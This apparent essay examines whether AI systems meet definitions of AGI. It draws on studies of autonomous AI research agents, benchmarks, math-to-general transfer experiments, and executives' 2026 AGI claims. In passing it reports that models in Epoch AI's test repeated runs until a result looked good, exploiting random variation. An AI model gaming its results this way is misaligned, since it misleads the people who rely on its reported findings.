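Kirgis and colleagues did not use ordinary anonymous review because its decisions vary too much. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, it found that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at AI-written research, one of which led to an accepted paper, but at an experimental venue that required an AI as first author.

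The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors also thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own.

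The agents' mistakes were errors of judgment. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested a few signals as possible detectors, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

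Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They did report their negative results honestly, unlike the models in Epoch AI's test. The difference may come from the task, since repeating runs until one looks good is most useful when there is a score to beat.

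Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own views on how to answer the question, and some of the people who designed the study had publicly doubted that AI would soon automate AI research. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these limitations. They also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. The model used up its budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, so the choice of model and harness probably does not explain the result.

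### Choosing experiments

A third study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), found AI ahead of human experts. The study aimed to measure research taste, defined as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark covers only designing experiments and interpreting results. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data, each with a score to improve.

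The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes all the code, runs it and reports the results. After each report, the model chooses what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on a single high-end processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work in the same way, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

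They compare the computing that each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed

If the expert's final score took 40 hours to reach and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between tasks. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

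Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 measures how quickly it reached a score, not how good its research was, and someone else had chosen the problem and decided what counted as progress. Speed has also improved faster than quality. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every fifteen months.

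### Why the three studies disagree

| | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a better training technique | Answer an open question and write a paper | Improve a score on a set problem |
| Score to aim for | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who wrote the code | The model | The model | A separate agent |
| Comparator | One successful published method | The standard of a leading conference | The best expert attempt on each task |
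| Main result | At most 15% of the human gain | Both papers rejected | 2.3 times as efficient |

Some of the difference is due to newer models, since Opus 5.5 is more recent than any model in the main part of the other two studies. But Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the original authors rejected, and its multiplier of 0.84 was close to that of the best experts. So the same model could nearly match good researchers when it had a score to improve, but could not produce an acceptable paper when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

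An extra experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, they hid the score and told the model only that one existed. The multiplier of another model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but an older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion.

AI was weak at judging results even on the tasks where it did well. The best human experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. In Epoch AI's test, the models exploited this kind of random variation, and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents dropped promising ideas after experiments too small to be conclusive.

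It also matters what an AI's score is compared with. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026) presents a benchmark of 45 AI research tasks, scored from 0 for no improvement on a working baseline to 100 for the best result possible in theory. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7, and no model averaged more than 6.2 on the tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Yi and Gosai conclude that AI cannot yet improve itself without people. But they report no human scores, and 100 is not always attainable, so 29.7 could be better or worse than an expert would manage.

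None of these studies found much invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran its own test of autonomous research and also found no fundamentally new method. All of this evidence comes from machine learning, where an experiment is a program that runs in hours. A biology experiment may take months, and nobody can run hundreds of them in a week.

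### A paper written from scratch

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, published predictions about several of these abilities on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra listed five tasks that AI would probably manage by December 31 and five harder ones that it probably would not, and expected roughly four predictions in each list to be correct.

| Area | Probably by the end of 2026 | Probably not by then |
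|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organise a wedding for 100 guests |

The other areas were video, playing games and designing games. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter.

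In August Cotra scored the predictions early, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad, and no AI was close to organising the wedding. The prediction about the paper was harder to score. Cotra first announced that it had failed, because AI agents had recently settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs. Several people objected that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. Cotra then called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because it had mainly been about the mathematics.

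The two sides were weighing different steps of research. If the hard part is finding and proving a result, Cotra is right. If an independent researcher also has to persuade readers, the objectors' case is stronger. Alpöge's English version of the Riemann proof that November was unreadable, which supports the objectors. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October support Cotra, at least if AI wrote them with little editing. "From scratch" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody supplied a draft, or that nobody supplied the question either. Under the second meaning, a paper that solves a famous open problem would not qualify.

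### Whether most scientists would pass

Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to derive general relativity. David Hilbert came close in 1915, after hearing Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory. If failing Hassabis's test meant lacking general intelligence, almost everyone who has ever worked in physics would lack it. Chen and colleagues make the same point about revolutionary breakthroughs in general. It also applies to the bet between Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, because the bet's criteria include a Nobel-level discovery.

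Hassabis could reply that the comparison is with the human brain, not the typical scientist. Einstein had a human brain, so a human brain can discover relativity. But no single brain can do everything that human brains can do, and Einstein would fail a test based on Mozart's best work. A better reply is that a company can run thousands of copies of a system at once, so a scientific community is a fairer comparison than one person. The physicists of 1911 collectively produced general relativity within four years.

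The objection is weaker if passing the test is treated as evidence of general intelligence rather than a requirement for it. Suppose one generally intelligent system in a thousand would derive the theory and no narrow system would. Failing would then multiply the odds that a system is generally intelligent by 0.999, barely changing them. Failing a test that most researchers pass would be much stronger evidence against general intelligence.

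The less extreme tests may also be harder for people than they look. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the human experts' submissions by originality and found that 72% combined existing components, 8% modified one, and none contained a new one. So an AI that invents no new component in 40 hours of computing is no worse in this respect than the experts. Few researchers could write a paper worthy of NeurIPS in six days on a question that was new to them, and Kirgis and colleagues did not have any researchers attempt this for comparison.

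Some of the agents' mistakes do not depend on how hard the question was. A competent doctoral student with six days would be unlikely to stop exploring after five hours, or to answer a fundamental criticism by adding caveats for the rest of the week. Giving such students the same questions, time and money would show how often they make these mistakes. The referees should not know which papers came from people, but they might guess from the agents' dense, heavily hedged prose. An editor could rewrite all the papers in one style, but the test would then no longer cover persuading others, which is the last step of research.

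## Whether these abilities imply general intelligence

Some people treat skill at code or mathematics as AGI already, or as the way to get there. Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay from an investment firm, calls coding agents the first example of AGI. Carina Hong, who founded the AI company Axiom, says that "math is AGI". Neither claim comes with a full argument, but something like this seems to lie behind both:

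1. Contributing useful software and proving new theorems require open-ended reasoning.
2. Anything that has open-ended reasoning can apply it in other fields.
3. Anything that can apply its reasoning across many fields is generally intelligent.
4. Therefore the two-ability system is AGI.

The conclusion follows only if "open-ended reasoning" means the same thing throughout. If it means whatever a system needs to write new code and proofs, premise 1 is true by definition, but nobody has shown that this reasoning works on anything else. If it means reasoning that works on any subject, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 becomes doubtful. A defender of the argument needs one meaning that makes both premises true.

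### Taelin's bet

In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant "as competently as myself", and called this an objective way to say "codes like Taelin". The blogger jessicata, who collects AI predictions and evaluates them each year, judged Taelin's prediction false.

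The definition is unusually easy to apply because it covers one kind of task and specifies whom to compare the AI with, and a program can check the answers. The best systems of 2026 almost certainly meet it, though Taelin's company did not build them. An internal Anthropic model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which few programmers could match.

Taelin can treat proving and coding as one skill because of the Curry-Howard correspondence, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard. In many programming languages every program has a type, which describes what it takes in and what it returns. The correspondence matches types with statements and programs with proofs:

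| Logic | Programming |
|---|---|
| A statement | A type |
| A proof of the statement | A program of that type |
| "If A, then B" | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| "A and B" | A pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B |
| Proof by induction | A program that calls itself on smaller inputs |

One way to prove that every list of numbers has a sorted version is to write a program that takes any list and returns the sorted list, along with evidence that the result is in order and contains the same numbers. Lean treats proofs as programs like this one and checks a proof by checking that the program has the right type, which is why Asterisk's *automating math* can describe a proof assistant as a programming language for proofs.

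Most open-source software is less like mathematics than this suggests. Types in a language such as Python do not normally express that a list is sorted, so an ordinary Python program is not a proof of anything interesting. And no one has a formal statement of what the users of a calendar program want.

Where the correspondence does hold, it weakens the case for AGI. If coding and proving are largely the same skill, a system that has both is less broad than it sounds. Taelin's program SupGen, for example, is not generally intelligent. It searches for a program that fits given examples. But in *SupGen*, a discussion on a Lean forum (Rute, 2025), Taelin wrote that it could already prove theorems, "almost by accident", because its programming language had types rich enough to state them.

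### Whether the work requires open-ended reasoning

Rute expected SupGen to be of limited use for mathematics because it could not choose the relevant theorems from a large library. Without such guidance, searching quickly becomes infeasible. If each step of a proof offers 100 possible moves, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps. But a program that has learned to narrow each step to two plausible moves has only about a million sequences to try, and Lean can reject the wrong ones.

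With an automatic proof checker, a system that is good at guessing which step to try can prove theorems with much less reasoning. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialised system that searched for Lean proofs, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though it could not hold an ordinary conversation.

Chess is the best-known case of the same mistake. In people, good chess takes planning, memory and judgment, so it seemed that a machine would need these too. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and using chess knowledge from its programmers and grandmasters, but it could not play draughts.

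Mathematics and software are much more varied than chess, which has one set of rules and one goal. A new theorem may need a definition nobody has thought of, and a bug report may involve tax law or the Islamic calendar. This variety is a good reason to think that the harder proofs and contributions need more than a narrow program. Maintaining a project for years, including handling disputes and difficult users, probably requires reasoning about almost anything. A one-line patch does not, and a system with both abilities may have produced only small patches and routine lemmas.

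### "AGI-complete" tasks

Another defense of the argument is that some tasks contain all the others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is such a task and, according to Musser, calls it "AGI-complete". To predict the next word of a text well, a model needs grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, since people write about everything. In humans, language is more separate from other abilities. Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such clean division.

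Since the 1980s, AI researchers have called some tasks "AI-complete", meaning that doing them would require general intelligence. They were wrong to include machine translation, which specialised programs later did well enough for everyday use without being able to do much else.

They borrowed the word from computer science, where people prove that a problem is complete. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding them is hard. Examples are Sudoku and fitting 300 exams into ten days without clashes. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. People prove this by finding a reduction, a quick procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) does this for a standard list of 21 problems,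 with Lean checking every reduction.

Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that finding a proof of limited length is NP-complete. For example, a theorem prover could schedule exams if it were given the clashes and asked to prove that a timetable exists. A short proof can just present the timetable. A machine that quickly found a short proof whenever one existed could therefore quickly solve every problem in NP, including protein-folding puzzles and delivery routes.

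This result is the closest thing to a theorem supporting Hong's slogan, but it assumes a machine that finds a proof whenever a short one exists, while the AI in question has proved only some theorems. The result also covers only problems whose solutions can be checked, which excludes tasks such as writing a letter of condolence or deciding whether to close a hospital ward.

It also matters who does the translating. Aaronson discusses an old philosophical argument that even a waterfall can be said to play chess, because someone could label the states of the water as positions and moves. Whoever made the labels would have to work out the good moves first, so the waterfall would contribute nothing. Computer scientists avoid such empty reductions by requiring that the translating procedure be too weak to solve the problem by itself. The same rule is useful for judging a theorem prover. If a consultant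 takes a month to turn a hospital's troubles into a precise mathematical problem, and a prover solves it overnight, most of the general intelligence was the consultant's. AlphaProof had similar help from the people who translated the Olympiad problems into Lean.

Nobody has found a reduction showing that any task is AGI-complete, and it is hard to see how anyone could. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) criticises an attempted proof that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI. It explains that a proof about human-like behaviour needs a mathematical definition of that behaviour, and there isn't one. Anyone trying to prove that mathematics or language is enough for general intelligence faces the same problem.

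Programming may be special for a different reason. A system that could write any possible program could write an AGI, if AGI is possible. But it would first have to work out which program to write, which is a much harder research problem than what the models failed to solve in Epoch AI's test. A system that could build an AGI also wouldn't necessarily be one, just as a programmer can write a chess program that plays better than she does.

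### Why skills go together in people

The idea that reasoning carries over to other fields comes from experience with people. Someone who proves theorems for a living can usually also follow a contract, plan a holiday and learn a card game, and people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Learning one skill does not necessarily produce others. In 1924 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that, among more than 8,000 American high school pupils, studying Latin or geometry improved general reasoning hardly more than studying other subjects did. People's abilities seem to go together mostly because they have common causes, such as health, schooling and a childhood in which everyone has to learn to talk, find their way around and get on with others. Theorem provers, unlike mathematicians, have not had such a childhood.

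Hong shows how uneven a person's abilities can be. In *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview by Madrona, an investor in her company, she says that she has no sense of direction and cannot picture objects in space. At school she solved geometry problems by turning them into algebra, which took her three times as long. Using a strong skill to get around a weak one is a good sign of general intelligence. A machine that did this within mathematics would be impressive, but premise 2 requires it to do so outside mathematics as well.

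Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. In people, a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among those released from September 2024, when companies began to offer models specialised in reasoning, it accounted for 64%. The drop could mean the models' skills are becoming less correlated, but the later group had only four models, and their scores on some of the tests were close to the maximum, which by itself weakens correlations.

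A single ability in people may be two separate abilities in a machine. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a game in which players look for tokens hidden in boxes and lose points for pointless searches. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record. In one version of the game, GPT-5 still scored only 0.63 when it saw the boxes as pictures. It scored 0.99 when the same information also came as text, so its trouble was in using the information it had been given, rather than in remembering it as the people had to.

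### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Code and proofs suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning. Open-ended writing has no such checker, and models trained without one tend to produce fluent but poor text. Hong likes mathematics because an attempt takes far less time than a physical experiment. Because code and proofs are easy to check, the ARC Prize Foundation doubts that skill at them reflects general ability.

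Researchers can test whether mathematical ability carries over to other subjects by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring its other skills. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other subjects better than those trained to imitate worked solutions.

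Researchers trained one copy of the model Qwen3-14B to imitate solutions and another by reinforcement learning. The copy that imitated solutions got much better at mathematics, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reported a similar experiment. They used reinforcement learning on the same starting model, with problems from the same collection, and also on Google's Gemma 3. Each cell gives the score before and after training on mathematics:

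| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.4% → 87.8% | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| Coding | 29.7% → 40.6% | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| Planning | 10.7% → 65.4% | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% → 70.0% | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7% → 40.7% | 35.8% → 29.1% | 61.2% → 60.2% |
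| Using tools | Not tested | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |

Coding improved clearly in Qwen and hardly at all in Gemma. Planning improved in Qwen but got worse in Gemma, while tool use got worse in Qwen but improved in Gemma. The two Qwen experiments gave conflicting results on following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a huge gain in planning, but much of it probably came from giving answers in a form that the test accepted, since the same untrained model scored 10.7% in their experiment and 54.3% in the later one.

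Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on both mathematics and code, making it the closest model in these experiments to an AI that contributes to open source and proves theorems. It did even better at planning (72.1%) but worse at following instructions (56.7%) and using tools (20.6%).

One tool-use problem was to get five facts about axolotls, a kind of salamander. The original Qwen sent the correct request to a fact-finding tool and stopped. After training on mathematics, it sent the same request, but then requested the tool's output, made up further exchanges and repeated the original request. Continuing to write may help with a long calculation, but it made the model fail this problem.

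Cheng and colleagues think the training mainly changes which approaches a model prefers. On 240 questions with 16 attempts each, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question before training and 2.66 after. (It also gained some, since 12.7% of its later attempts used an approach that had not appeared in the earlier 16.) In a simplified mathematical model of this, the chance of choosing an approach that works on a new task becomes

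P(works, after training) = P₀(favoured and works) / P₀(favoured)

P₀ is the probability before training, and the favoured approaches are those that the training rewarded most on similar problems. For example, a model might use approaches A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before training on mathematics that favours A and B. Its chance of success on a new task then rises from 50% to 62.5% if only A works, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works. Getting better at mathematics can therefore help or harm another skill, depending on whether the two need the same approach.

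Conversation seems to need a different one. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each:

| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Coding | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended conversation | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation, scored by a program that predicts human preferences, improved performance in mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on conversation did. This is a problem for the argument, which depends on skill transferring from mathematics to open-ended subjects.

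Other experiments also found uneven transfer between subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited from training in other subjects, while logic, simulation and work with tables gained little. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on those same tasks. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.07% to as much as 24.08%, and made coding worse.

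This evidence contradicts premise 2 as a claim about every reasoning system. It supports a weaker version, since training on mathematics often helps with nearby subjects. But before this training began, every model in these experiments had already been trained on a vast amount of text on all sorts of subjects, so some of the improvement probably came from better use of existing knowledge. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a system trained only on code and proofs would become good at anything else. The models were also small. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that leading models transfer more of their training to new tasks, though outsiders don't know which tasks Astra was trained on.

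### Whether wide reasoning is enough

According to premise 3, a system that can reason about any subject has general intelligence. Henry Molaison's case supports this premise, since it would be strange to say that his amnesia left him without general intelligence. But many definitions of AGI require more than reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues also require long-term memory, and Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills.

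Some of the people who popularised the term AGI apply different criteria. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading far less. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel's standard is very demanding as a test of human-level ability, since most people could not do his work.

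Premise 3 is therefore true under some definitions and false under others.

### Three cases

Suppose a company combines a theorem prover and a coding agent, with a switch that sends each request to the right one. Both have excellent records, but the system does nothing when asked to help with a birthday party. It has both abilities and is plainly not AGI, so if such a system is possible, the two abilities do not imply general intelligence.

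AlphaProof was a specialised prover, so a narrow system can already prove theorems. It is harder to imagine a narrow system that contributes to open source. One could fix simple bugs, but a program that satisfied maintainers for years could probably also help with unrelated tasks, such as organising a party. The argument that these abilities imply general intelligence is therefore most convincing when the contributions are sustained over years.

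Now suppose the company adds a third program for contracts, a fourth for chemistry lessons, and so on up to 10,000. Under a definition that counts tasks, the collection becomes AGI at some point, although none of the programs has improved. It would not be AGI under Chollet's definition unless it could also learn tasks that nobody had built a program for. The switch would matter more as the collection grew, because it would have to work out what an unfamiliar request called for. At the extreme, the collection would become Maudlin's look-up table. Aaronson points out that a table covering every possible conversation would be finite but far too big to fit in the observable universe. A real system that can handle whatever people ask must therefore do something cleverer than look up answers.

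The second case is a general model that happens to do both. It can also plan the party, draft the contract and teach the chemistry, but it has the same record of merged pull requests and checked proofs as the pair joined by a switch. It could still do the rest if it had never learned Lean or any programming language, so these two abilities aren't what make it general.

Even so, someone who heard in December 2026 that a system could do both would be right to guess that it was a general-purpose language model, because the best-known systems with both abilities, such as Astra and Claude, are models of this kind. The guess relies on how companies currently build AI, and it would become less reliable if specialised systems became cheaper or better. It is also only a guess about breadth, since a model can attempt almost anything and still do much of it worse than the people a particular definition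 compares it with.

The third case is a hospital nurse who has never written a program and last did algebra at school. She notices that a patient's confusion began after a change of medicine, calms a frightened family, and learns a new records system in a week. She has general intelligence, so neither ability is necessary for it in people. Even most mathematics enthusiasts would fail a test based on hard proofs. According to Hong, more than half of the undergraduates who enter the Putnam competition score zero out of 120. Hong won an award for scoring 39, and Axiom's system scored 120.

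A defender of the argument might say that the nurse has open-ended reasoning too and has never used it on proofs. That is probably true, but our evidence for it is her work on the ward. The best way to find out whether a machine has the same ability is to give it problems like hers, where the facts are incomplete, other people are involved and no program can check the answer.

### The verdict under each definition

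We assume that the two-ability system writes its proofs in Lean and that some of its theorems are hard. No record of code and proofs can show that the system lacks some other ability, so such a record can never rule out general intelligence. We can rule it out for two systems joined by a switch, one for code and one for proofs, because we know that the pair can do nothing else.

| Definition of AGI | Two-ability system | Pair joined by a switch | Missing fact that would decide the case of the two-ability system |
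|---|---|---|---|
| Taelin's | Yes | Yes | None |
| OpenAI's charter | Cannot tell | No | Whether it outperforms people at most other paid work, measured by value |
| High-level machine intelligence | Cannot tell | No | Whether people still do any task better or more cheaply |
| Forecasting Research Institute's | Cannot tell | No | How it compares with strong professionals in other non-physical occupations, and what it costs to run |
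| Competent AGI | Cannot tell | No | Whether it matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks and can learn new ones |
| Minimal AGI | Cannot tell | No | Whether months of searching would turn up an ordinary mental task that it fails |
| Full AGI | Cannot tell | No | Whether it can match the rarest human achievements in every field, including the arts |
| Powerful AI | Cannot tell | No | Whether it is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in fields such as biology and writing |
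| Hendrycks and colleagues' | Cannot tell | No | Its scores in the other domains, especially memory |
| Chen and colleagues' | Cannot tell | No | Whether it can converse and reason well in many other fields |
| Agüera y Arcas's | Cannot tell | No | Whether it can handle open-ended requests in ordinary language |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | A choice of reference machine and a minimum score, since the formula supplies neither |
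| ARC Prize's | Cannot tell | No | How much practice it needs to learn unfamiliar skills, compared with people |
| Hassabis's | Cannot tell | No | Whether it can invent important conjectures and perform consistently at other mental tasks |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Cannot tell | No | Whether it can choose its own questions and change course when the evidence goes against it |

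## How to decide that a system has met a definition

Most of the verdicts in that table depend on a missing fact, so someone has to find that fact and then decide whether the system meets the definition. In September 2026, two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, but neither explained how to check.

### What Brockman and Huang said

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios, he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model that qualified might be the previous one, Astra or the next one, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI had once expected that everyone would recognise the moment AGI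 arrived, and he admitted that this had not happened.

Brockman's colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu reports that a week earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company had not quite reached AGI, but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Around the same time Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. Measuring progress as a percentage requires a scale with a known end, and OpenAI's charter does not provide one.

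Three days after the launch, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said with no such hedging that "AGI has arrived", in a reply to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Huang may still be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to want evidence from somebody else. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports.

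### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, examined both statements. It found that neither came with a definition, a test or a threshold for the evidence. In The Next Web's slightly different account, Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which isn't a test either.

The Society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, starting with Turing's. Some of the older ones leave a judge with a lot to settle:

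| Proposed test | What the machine has to do | What a judge still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in a typed conversation | How long the conversation lasts and how skilled the questioners are |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | How much explanation is enough, since nobody can fully explain a large model's output |
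| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Whether a system with no body fails or is exempt |
| Robot Student Test | Take university courses alongside people and earn the degree | Which degree, and how much help from staff is normal |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Which jobs, and what share of them |

For the first two tests, the Society could cite only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models. Astra's own results were mostly on recent benchmarks. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using ordinary computer programs) and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working at a command line). ARC Prize had tested Astra on unfamiliar games. The Society took these results as evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but found that nobody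 had directly tested Astra on others.

Judges have no agreed way to combine scores from different tests. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. A judge who accepts this still has to decide how many tests are enough and how to treat those a system has not taken.

### Which system, in which harness

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only translated it into Lean and checked it. The solution should not be added to Astra's record, because results from several systems should not all be credited to one of them.

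Suppose a definition requires ten abilities, and a company has one model with four of them, a second with another three and a third with the last three. The company can truthfully announce that its AI has done all ten things, although none of its models can do more than four. It could combine the models into one system, but the judge would then have to test that system, including how well it sends each request to the right model.

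A single name can cover several systems. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. A model may be able to do a task that its safeguards make it refuse, so the unrestricted version seems better for testing ability, but it is the wrong one to test if the question is what customers can buy.

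The harness is part of the system too, since Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games depending on the harness. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model's memory sits in its internal settings or in a file of notes, as long as the whole system can learn and adapt. This is reasonable if the definition is about what a system can do.

A more elaborate harness isn't always better. Brockman said that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions that showed its models how to do various jobs, and that a number of these now made Astra perform worse. A judge who tested Astra with last year's instructions would therefore underestimate it. But if OpenAI could write new instructions for every task, the test would partly measure OpenAI's skill at writing instructions. A sensible compromise is to let the company choose one harness before it sees the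 tasks, and use it for all of them.

### How much help, and at what cost

Human help can matter a lot to a verdict, as in the Riemann proof, where a mathematician chose the direction of the work. But it is hard to define what counts as help. In an OpenAI comparison that Huxiu describes, two models had to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked silently for 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into.

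A judge who counts every human reply as help would mark Astra down for asking, although a good web designer would have asked the same thing. Morris and colleagues, in their levels of AGI, treat knowing when to ask as part of what makes a system general. It seems better for the judge to freely allow information that only the client has, such as their industry, and to record any help with the work itself, such as a hint about how to fix the site's search page.

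People also help a system before and after a test, by choosing tasks that suit it and selecting which attempts to show. Huxiu notes that nearly all the impressive early examples of Astra's work came from people who had advance access or a partnership with OpenAI. One of OpenAI's demonstrations compressed an operation that took 2 minutes 54 seconds into 15 seconds of video, according to a footnote. Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got an early look.

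Cost limits vary widely. Suppose a lawyer would charge $20,000 for a legal brief. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows a system to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so the AI could spend up to $100,000 on the brief. The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage suggests a limit of about $1 million of computing per task, plus ten weeks of one person's time. If "task" there means a single brief, a system could win the bet's point for legal briefs at a price no client would pay. The higher limit suits a test of whether AI can do something at all, while the lower one is better for judging whether it will change how lawyers work.

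### How reliable

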